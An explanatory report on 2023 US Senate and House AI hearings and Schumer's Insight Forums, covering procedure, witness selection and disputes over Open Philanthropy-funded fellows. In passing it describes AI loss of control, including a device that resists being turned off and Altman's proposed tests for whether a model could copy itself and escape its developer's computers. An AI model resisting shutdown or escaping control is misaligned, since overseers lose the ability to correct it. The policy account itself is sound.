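# AI safety researchers before the US Congress in 2023: the hearings and the Senate AI Insight Forums

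## What were the 2023 hearings and the AI Insight Forums?

In 2023, committees of the United States Congress held several public hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). From September to December, Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, also hosted nine closed discussions, which he called AI Insight Forums. In both settings, researchers and company heads told lawmakers that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The central hearing on that subject was on 25 July, when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and two professors of computer science, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

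Congress turned to AI in 2023 mostly because of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. Lawmakers were also thinking about social media, which they had largely failed to regulate. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not want to "let the techies figure it out" a second time.

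Warnings from people in the field added to the pressure. In March an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among its lead signatories, and by December it had nearly 34,000 signatures, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). In May many leading researchers and executives signed a short statement that placed the danger from AI alongside that of pandemics and nuclear war. Good Morning America (2023) used the phrase "risk of extinction" in its headline about the statement.

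On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported. In a speech four days later, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the July hearing, praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

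The terms overlap, and witnesses did not always distinguish them. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, through misuse or loss of control. Amodei's example was a large biological attack by people who could not have managed it without an AI system's help. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Russell was referring to this when he cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control once they surpassed human abilities. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can correct them or shut them down. Blumenthal gave the example of a device that is in effect "programmed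 to resist any turning off". The safety witnesses, meaning the people who raised such dangers with Congress that year, included academics, company heads and analysts.

### How a hearing works

A hearing is a session of a committee or subcommittee. A chair from the majority party presides, and the senior member from the other party is called the ranking member. On 25 July, Blumenthal was the chair and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended.

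Witnesses before most Senate committees must submit a written statement at least a day ahead and then give a short version aloud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The written statement is often much fuller. Russell's takes up about twenty pages in the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), though he spoke for only a few minutes. Most committees rarely ask for an oath at legislative hearings and keep it for investigations and confirmations. But the Judiciary Committee customarily swears in witnesses, so Amodei, Bengio and Russell all testified under oath.

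Senators then ask questions, commonly taking turns by party and seniority. Several committees limit each senator's time, some to five minutes per witness. Blumenthal allowed seven-minute rounds and expected more than one. Staff often draft the questions, and senators can send more in writing after the hearing. The committee must put a transcript or recording online within 21 business days, so anyone can check what senators asked and what witnesses told them in July 2023. It usually prints the full hearing later, with the written statements attached.

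### Schumer's framework and the forums

Schumer set out his alternative on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. His speech, published by the Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, had one part on principles and one on procedure.

The principles made up the SAFE Innovation framework. Innovation came first, as the "north star". The letters stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability:

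- Security meant keeping AI from foreign adversaries and criminal groups, but also protecting workers from losing their livelihoods.
- Accountability covered harms such as racial bias in hiring, as well as payment for artists and inventors whose work the systems use.
- Foundations meant democracy, and elections above all.
- Explainability meant that a user should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another.

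None of this was legislative text. Loss of control had no heading of its own, but Schumer named "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers, after job losses, misinformation and new weapons, and listed "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among his ten topics for the forums.

Schumer wanted a new procedure for AI. Congress had decades of experience with labor or health care but almost none with AI, he said, and even experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask. In an ordinary hearing, each member asks about a different issue, five minutes at a time. He argued that AI would have become something else by the time that process produced laws. He proposed that developers, scientists, union leaders and skeptics argue with each other in one room instead, doing "years of work in a matter of months". Senators and their staff would "just listen",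 he said at a July event that VentureBeat covered.

Schumer intended the forums to give the committees a base of knowledge to draft from rather than replace them. He called the committees the "key drivers" of any AI policy, and by his count in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, they had already held at least eight hearings on AI by early September. He ran the forums with Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico. The four had begun with briefings for senators only, one of them classified. Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) described the letter of 6 June in which they announced those briefings.

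The calendar below lists the nine forums alongside the main hearings at which catastrophe came up. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, took part in the House hearing in June, and Hendrix (2023) published a record of it in *Transcript*. The September hearing covered an outline for legislation that, according to Senator Blumenthal's office, included an independent oversight body and *licensing*, which requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems.

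| Date (2023) | Session | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Hearing, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Rules for AI | Sam Altman of OpenAI and others |
| 22 June | Hearing, House Science Committee | AI and the national interest | Jason Matheny and others |
| 25 July | Hearing, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Principles for regulation | Amodei, Bengio, Russell |
| 12 September | Hearing, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Legislating on AI | Industry and academic witnesses |
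| 13 September | Forum 1 | Opening discussion | 22 guests |
| 24 October | Forum 2 | Innovation | 21 guests |
| 1 November | Forum 3 | Workforce | 15 guests |
| 1 November | Forum 4 | High-impact uses of AI | 16 guests |
| 8 November | Forum 5 | Democracy and elections | 18 guests |
| 8 November | Forum 6 | Privacy and liability | 16 guests |
| 29 November | Forum 7 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 guests |
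| 6 December | Forum 8 | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 guests |
| 6 December | Forum 9 | National security | 21 guests |

Only the eighth forum had catastrophe as its assigned topic. The "alignment" in its title means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. By then few senators were attending. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that the two sessions on 1 November drew mostly staff; there were floor votes that day. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts who attended any part of the eighth forum, though more guests and staff were there than usual.

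### The first forum

Schumer invited all 100 senators to the much larger opening session on 13 September, and more than 65 came. The 22 guests included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, and union and civil rights leaders. A schedule obtained by Axios described the forums as "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing". In practice, the four hosts could ask questions, but the other senators could not ask questions or make remarks.

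*Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic they chose, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, raised existential risk. Zuckerberg brought up "open source" AI, which in 2023 usually meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed licensing. Deborah Raji of Berkeley, the only academic invited, tried to draw attention to harms AI was already causing.

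This does not seem to have fixed the fault Schumer had found with hearings. Having 22 people each speak for three minutes on a topic of their choice is at least as scattered as giving each senator five minutes. Shorter guest lists did not solve the problem. The fourth forum gave sixteen people two hours, and some told Miller that they had felt rushed. The format did, however, get senators to attend. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" and said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

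In a widely reported moment, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and, by his account in the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* of his remarks outside the room, every person raised a hand. He took it as a message that Congress had to try to act. But the question was so broad that saying yes committed nobody to much. Krishna opposed the licenses that other companies favored. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal office for technical standards. The Washington Times (2023) reported that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, left thinking that senators were not close to agreeing on any overarching framework.

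The vote was perhaps more useful as a starting point. Schumer reminded the guests of it when he opened the second forum in October. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who was there, thought the vote had shifted the discussion from whether to regulate to what to regulate and how.

### The dispute over closed doors

Schumer closed the forums to the press and the public, and critics objected well before the first one met. In June the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that assesses national AI policies, wrote to him about the senators-only briefings. It argued that Congress should do its work in the open and that, if senators had identified risks from AI, the public should have a record of them. After the September session, some journalists asked how anyone could hold such a meeting to account, and others dismissed it as "scripted political theater".

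Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended and complained afterwards that the senators had to "sit there and ask no questions". Two days earlier she had objected that technology companies would get to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies, whose heads he wanted to testify in public hearings.

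Warren's second complaint goes too far. The guests included the president of the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American unions), the head of a national civil rights coalition, and Raji, and none of them had come to agree with Zuckerberg. Her first complaint is harder to answer. At the July hearing, Hawley used his opening questions to ask Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei could not give an exact figure. Hawley then cited press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed under oath that this sounded "broadly correct". Hawley did not attend the first forum, and he could not have asked anyone that question there if he had.

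The hosts defended the forums by saying that they decided nothing. Young told VentureBeat that they would let senators explore topics in depth while keeping the committees "in the driver's seat" on legislation. Schumer said that such a technical field required expert help. He compared the process to the making of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put around $280 billion into semiconductors and research (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Leaving legislation to the committees answers the worry that companies would write the law behind closed doors, but not the worry that they would influence it, since Schumer expected the committees to draw on what they learned from the forums.

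Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, made a better argument for privacy. He told Fortune (2023) that the senators who came were trying to learn, and that nobody was after a "partisan zinger TV moment". Venkatasubramanian granted that people speak more directly without an audience, but called it a tradeoff because nobody can then hold them to what they say.

The hosts did make the forums somewhat less secret by publishing written statements, such as those in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office. Their later policy roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), links to the guests' statements in an appendix. These statements give the guests' prepared positions but not the questions, the replies or who conceded a point. For those,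 the public has to rely on official summaries, remarks to reporters and what guests later told journalists such as Miller.

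## How were the witnesses who warned of catastrophe chosen?

Neither the Judiciary subcommittee nor the forum hosts ever explained why they invited particular people to warn them about AI. Senate chairs do not have to give reasons, and Blumenthal gave none for Amodei, Bengio and Russell beyond praising them. The forum hosts published general criteria for their guest lists but did not say who suggested each name. Outsiders have mostly inferred the reasons from who appeared, who employed them and who funded their employers. One set of inferences, about advisers whose salaries came from a foundation worried about existential risk, became a news story in October 2023.

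### The chair's choice

Witnesses can testify at a Senate hearing only if they are invited. The Congressional Research Service explains that committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter of invitation. Committees generally try to get a range of views, but they are free to invite only people who share the same view.

Minority-party members of a committee can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask before it ends. They rarely invoke this rule because the two parties usually agree on the witness list informally. Republicans could have used it to request a skeptic in July, but there is no sign that they did. Hawley opened by thanking Blumenthal's staff for organizing the hearings.

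People outside the committee also suggest witnesses. In its checklist for planning a hearing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) advises staff to select witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders". At the July hearing, for example, when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell about artists' rights, he said he was not really an expert on copyright but that his colleague Pam Samuelson would be a great witness for a future hearing. People presumably make most such recommendations by phone or email, and nobody publishes them.

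### Who usually testifies

The fullest data on congressional witnesses come from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, which covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts them by affiliation into 18 types. About a quarter came from the executive branch, just under 9 percent from corporations, and about 8.5 percent from universities and think tanks together. The committee chair decides who testifies, though other members of the majority may recommend people.

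They then compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill attached. Without a bill, committees invited fewer witnesses, from a narrower range of groups, and more of them were officials, researchers or corporate representatives. With a bill, a larger share came from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Their explanation is that a chair who has not yet committed to a bill is free to look for technical information, whereas a chair with a bill wants to know who will support it and who will oppose it.

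The July hearing looks like the first kind, because Blumenthal said its goal was to prepare for legislation, and he called two professors and a company head. It fits another of the study's findings less well. Officials make up a larger share of House committee witnesses, by about 2.6 percentage points, when the same party holds the chamber and the White House. Democrats held both the Senate and the presidency in July 2023, yet no official sat on the panel. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the findings are tendencies across thousands of House hearings and this was a single Senate panel of three people.

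The study also doesn't show whether chairs prefer witnesses who agree with them, because it classifies witnesses by employer, not by opinion. It measures variety by squaring each employer type's share of the witnesses at a hearing, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. The July hearing, with two university witnesses and one from a corporation, scores 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44. The highest possible score for three witnesses is 0.67. The July score would have been the same if Blumenthal had replaced Russell with a professor who thought talk of extinction was nonsense.

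Ban, Park and You go further in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), a summary of their later book, and write that legislators strategically choose witnesses who align with their goals. That is probably true, but the evidence in the earlier paper is indirect. The mix of witnesses' affiliations shifts with partisan conditions in ways that strategic choice would explain.

A committee that invites a researcher may not want to learn anything, either. In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You examined transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and found that members of both parties grandstand more when questioning researchers, especially those from think tanks.

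### The July panel

All three witnesses on 25 July feared a catastrophe, and the subcommittee called nobody to argue that such fears were exaggerated. This was a little unusual, because committees often use panels so that members can hear witnesses who disagree answer each other.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Blumenthal called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in about twelve years in Congress. He gave a reason for each witness. Amodei's company had set out to build AI that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", Bengio was one of the "godfathers of AI", and Russell's writing and testimony had shaped regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. Blumenthal had read their statements beforehand and found them "objective, fact-based". He did not say whether he had looked for a skeptic or decided against inviting one. He seems to have thought of the danger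 more as something experts could describe to him than as a dispute in which he needed to hear both sides.

One contact before the hearing is documented. Near the end of the hearing, while asking about tests for biological dangers, Blumenthal reminded Amodei of "a conversation that you and I had" about how Anthropic had done them, but he gave no date. Committee staff sometimes meet witnesses in advance to go over procedure and answer questions, so the conversation could have followed the invitation rather than led to it. Blumenthal also told the three witnesses that he had read a number of their writings, but did not say when.

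Blumenthal probably wanted expert support for a law he already had in mind. Before anyone testified, he said he had concluded the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he listed licensing and independent testing among the rules he was considering. Bengio and Russell favored both ideas. Seeking such support would be ordinary, and it would fit what Ban and her colleagues say about legislators generally. But he did not simply pick people who would repeat his views. Bengio and Russell had both signed the March letter asking for a pause, and Blumenthal said at the hearing that he did not expect one.

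The subcommittee's other panels that year were more mixed. In May it heard from Altman, New York University emeritus professor Gary Marcus, and IBM's Christina Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. In September it heard from executives at Nvidia and Microsoft and from Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. The July hearing was the only one of the three with more professors than company witnesses.

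In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examines all six hearings the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She argues that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and that senators adopted its assumptions, such as the idea that nobody can stop AI's development. Her figures do not quite support "overwhelmingly". She counts ten of sixteen participants as industry but also says that 21 people testified, and ten of 21 would be just under half. She also labels Bengio as partly from industry, though he is a professor who heads an academic institute. Still, companies plainly had more seats than any other group. Leach's main complaint, about industry's share of the witnesses, is separate from the complaint that a panel had no skeptic. Both arguably apply in part to the July hearing, where Amodei was the first witness and which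 leaned somewhat toward both industry and catastrophe.

### The forum guest lists

The forum hosts had stated criteria. In their 2024 roadmap, written as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they said they had wanted experts with different perspectives who could challenge one another. For each forum they aimed to include:

- developers, deployers and users of AI, from startups to established companies
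- suppliers of key hardware and software
- academics and civil society, a category that ran from AI researchers and think tanks to unions and civil rights leaders

The criteria concerned where a guest worked and did not mention how worried about AI a guest should be. The roadmap does not explain how the hosts chose individual guests from the three broad categories.

Miller counted 108 guests at the first six forums: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. After the seventh forum, Miller's total was 127, including 13 people from labor unions. Fortune counted 165 guests across all the forums, but the number of individuals was slightly lower because two people attended more than one.

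The balance of guests varied considerably between sessions. Ryan-Mosely, writing for MIT Technology Review, found that the list for the opening forum heavily favored technology executives. Miller thought the ninth forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced. Of its 21 guests, only two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union, while the others mostly represented technology and defense interests.

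A count by sector says little about how the hosts treated catastrophic risk, because people in industry disagreed about it as much as anyone. The eighth forum, the one on doomsday scenarios, is the best place to look. Its 17 guests fall into these groups by employer:

| Employer | Guests | Reported views of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors (7) | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific), Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) | Russell said that nearly all the guests who saw no risk had a financial interest |
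| Universities (4) | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Renée Cummings (Virginia), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Alexander Titus (Southern California) | Bengio and Russell feared loss of control |
| Think tanks and other nonprofits (5) | Okezue Bell (Fidutam), Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) | Bourgon thought the risk unacceptably high; Omaar compared it to other unproven risks; Bell emphasized present harms that could grow |
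| Unions (1) | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO) | None reported |

Three of the 17 guests, Bengio, Russell and Bourgon, were definitely safety witnesses. Kaplan and Mądry probably were too, though this is partly a guess from their jobs. Kaplan had co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei represented in July, and Mądry was OpenAI's head of preparedness. Omaar was skeptical, and Bell wanted to start with discrimination and disinformation. Miller's account doesn't include the views of the other ten. Even with Kaplan and Mądry included, the people known to be most worried about catastrophe made up less than a third of the guests at the session devoted to it.

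Russell told Miller that he was "a little surprised" to find people there with a vested interest in denying extreme risk. Their presence was not very surprising, because the hosts had said they wanted experts to challenge each other, and a session without doubters would have repeated the July hearing. Kaplan and Mądry also had a financial interest in AI, but they worked for companies that told Congress it could be very dangerous.

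### Horizon fellows and Open Philanthropy's money

On 13 October 2023, a month after the first forum, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use data to decide how to do the most good, and had long worried about threats to human survival from future AI.

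The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon says Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. That year, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, technology advisers whom the institute places in government and think tanks. By October 2023, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of the four forum hosts, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had one who came to Congress directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee.

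Open Philanthropy also funded research at institutions whose staff testified. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its head, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, and these grants made up almost all of its funding. Matheny spoke to the House Science Committee about long-term risks. Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, spoke about them to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee in September. Chang, who attended the eighth forum, and Anna Puglisi, who attended the ninth, were also from CSET.

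The network also had connections to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. Matheny became a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Dario Amodei is the only one of the three July witnesses whom the article ties to this network.

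Alstott also approached Congress more directly, according to Bordelon. In an email of 19 April, he sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another group of policy organizations, and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. Five months later, Alstott testified before the Senate. Nobody has shown that sharing the proposal led to his selection, but committees can more easily think of an expert as a witness when staffers already know his work.

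Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it grew partly because Congress had too few staff who understood technology. Ban and colleagues trace part of this shortage to 1995, when a new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on scientific questions since the 1970s. The two House committees that had used the office most then cut the share of researchers among their witnesses by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest this happened because staff had relied on the office to help them find and judge outside experts.

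Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Bordelon that government offices should have their own permanent experts and that he looked forward to a day when programs like his were unnecessary. His answer is a fair explanation of why fellows exist, but it leaves open who should pay them.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers when those funders might benefit. Because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, he saw the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

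David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the program's connections. He asked readers to imagine that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had an apparently independent foundation that supplied congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

Raji and Venkatasubramanian were more concerned that Congress would neglect the harms of existing systems, and Raji added that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Venkatasubramanian compared the network to the one Eric Schmidt had built in Washington, and thought lawmakers might follow its advice without knowing the interests behind it.

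Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policy goals, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from there. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start. He dismissed the idea that the foundation or its funders were seeking to profit. He said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

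The research institutions defended their independence in similar terms. RAND said its rules kept funders from influencing its findings, and that it had checked Matheny's position with Anthropic's trust for conflicts of interest. CSET said it had full control over its research and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasized present harms.

Spokespeople for Heinrich and Blumenthal said the senators made their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson added that the senator's fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with his licensing plans. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had only limited involvement in AI policy. Rounds's office did not respond to several requests for comment.

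The practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technology fellows there. The suggestion that Open Philanthropy sought profit seems weak, since the foundation exists to give money away and Moskovitz had pledged his returns. Anthropic was not even a reliable ally on licensing, which its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed in June.

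The worry about ideas is stronger than the worry about financial gain. A funder can shape what Congress pays attention to without profiting from it, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted more attention for catastrophic risk. In an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document therefore suggests that an interest in catastrophe was welcome, but does not prove that anyone screened applicants. Skaggs was right that lawmakers should know who pays their advisers, but "hidden" is an overstatement, since Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

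### Did a fellow choose a witness?

There is no public evidence that a Horizon fellow chose or proposed any of the people who warned Congress about catastrophe in 2023, and Bordelon's article does not allege it. The closest it comes is describing photographs from inside the first forum that show at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. The hosts had invited relevant Senate staff, so the fellows' attendance does not show that they helped choose the guests.

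Some accounts of Bordelon's article overstated what it said. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing it for Fortune four days later, wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", but Bordelon had written only that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing bills and helping lawmakers understand AI. An Open Philanthropy web page described "drafting legislation" as part of the job, so it is reasonable to infer that fellows influenced bills. They may also have influenced invitations, because staff find witnesses and fellows work alongside staff.

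The guest lists are some evidence against the suspicion that Horizon fellows tried to get mostly safety witnesses invited. Three offices with fellows helped run the forums, yet Raji and Venkatasubramanian, two of the network's sharpest critics, both received invitations. Only the eighth of the nine forums was about catastrophe, and it included people who thought the risk was zero. The July panel fits the suspicion better, since all three witnesses feared catastrophe and Blumenthal's office had a fellow by October. But these facts don't show that a fellow influenced the choice, which Blumenthal's own interest in the subject could also explain.

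Later work has not established how these witnesses were chosen. During Donald Trump's second term, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy. It also discussed effective altruists' support for export controls as a way to limit China's military use of AI. In 2026, Leach examined whether the companies that testified had influenced the Judiciary hearings.

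Fame is probably enough to explain the choice of the July witnesses. Bengio and Russell had been among the lead signatories of the most publicized letter in the field, and Amodei ran one of the seven companies that made commitments to the White House that month. Blumenthal's staff would not have needed a fellow to suggest them. Fame is a weaker explanation for Bourgon, who ran a much less famous nonprofit, and nobody has said publicly who put him on the list.

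## What did Congress hear about catastrophic risk outside the July hearing?

Congress had been hearing about catastrophic risk for months before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in July, often from people who worked on national security. Jason Matheny of RAND appeared before four committees or subcommittees between February and June 2023. He had run the research agency that develops technology for American intelligence and had worked in the Biden White House. He talked about AI mainly as a source of new weapons. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus of New York University raised dangers from the AI systems themselves.

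### Matheny's spring testimony

On 28 February, Matheny spoke to the House intelligence committee about two threats to national security, synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and AI (RAND, 2023). Eight days later, he discussed them together before the Senate's homeland security committee. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) said the country was unprepared for three uses of AI: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation, and the design of advanced biological weapons.

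He gave four reasons why AI was an unusually hard problem for security agencies. Private companies build it, often outside the government's security arrangements. It advances faster than agencies can reorganize. The people who can judge it mostly work in industry and have rarely worked on national security. It also lacks the usual signs intelligence services look for, so an analyst watching from outside can't easily tell a harmless use from a malicious one, or an accident from an attack, or be certain who was responsible.

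Matheny made eight recommendations. The most far-reaching was to treat the powerful computing hardware behind AI as critical infrastructure, and to consider rules for tracking where it goes and how people use it. He also suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI, but did not say what it should contain. He said federal agencies should buy only systems with safeguards against misbehavior, whether caused by accidents or adversaries. He wanted more money for biodefense because AI might help people design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. The other four recommendations concerned cyber defense, international standards, intelligence on foreign developers, and temporary government posts for industry experts.

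The three-page statement provides little evidence for its most alarming claim, though a short statement to a committee does not have to prove everything. Its footnotes support what Matheny wrote about America's lead and about Chinese and Russian ambitions, but he cited nothing on pathogens and gave no probabilities or dates. The witness list, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also includes Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a skeptic. Venkatasubramanian later called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims rested on and how likely they were to come true, questions Matheny did not answer in his March statement.

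On 19 April, Matheny testified to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quoted him as saying that the use of large models to develop cyber and biological weapons "poses grave risks". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary of the same testimony, Matheny wrote that he thought such weapons would most likely come from someone using a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. This helps explain his interest in tracking hardware. If the danger starts with American models and chips, Washington has some power over it, even when the attacker is abroad.

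### Alstott's licensing proposal

On the same day, Matheny's RAND colleague Jeff Alstott sent the email described earlier about the licensing proposal he had shared with some 40 congressional staffers. The proposal was meant to get Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott told the recipients that it was "not a RAND report".

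Staffers from both parties had a detailed licensing proposal at least 27 days before Altman, whom people often associate with the idea, proposed licensing in public on 16 May. The version the staffers had was also much more specific than what Congress had heard in March from Matheny, who asked only that the government consider a framework. The hearing record leaves out this proposal, the most concrete one RAND's experts made that spring.

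RAND explained the secrecy by saying the draft wasn't final. That is plausible, since people in Washington often circulate unfinished proposals. But the secrecy left companies and open-source developers who might have needed a license with no public text to object to. It isn't publicly known which offices received the draft, so any claim that it shaped the questions senators asked in May would be a guess.

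### What the May witnesses feared

Nine of the Judiciary subcommittee's eleven members attended the hearing on 16 May, compared with five in July. Four other senators joined the May hearing, which lasted nearly three hours and dealt mostly with elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children's safety.

Extinction came up almost by accident in the Senate Judiciary Committee record, when Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman did not correct him. He talked about employment, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and predicted that better jobs would replace those it eliminated.

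Marcus told the senators that he did not believe unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman then said he feared that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. His answer was much vaguer than the remark Blumenthal had read out.

Altman became more specific when senators asked what a regulator should look for. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and whether it could help someone create a new biological agent. So he raised both misuse and loss of control ten weeks before the July hearing, but only as things to test for, and he said little about how either might lead to disaster. Near the end, he said it was appropriate that the hearing had mostly dealt with current risks. He asked senators to make time as well for the challenges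 of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away.

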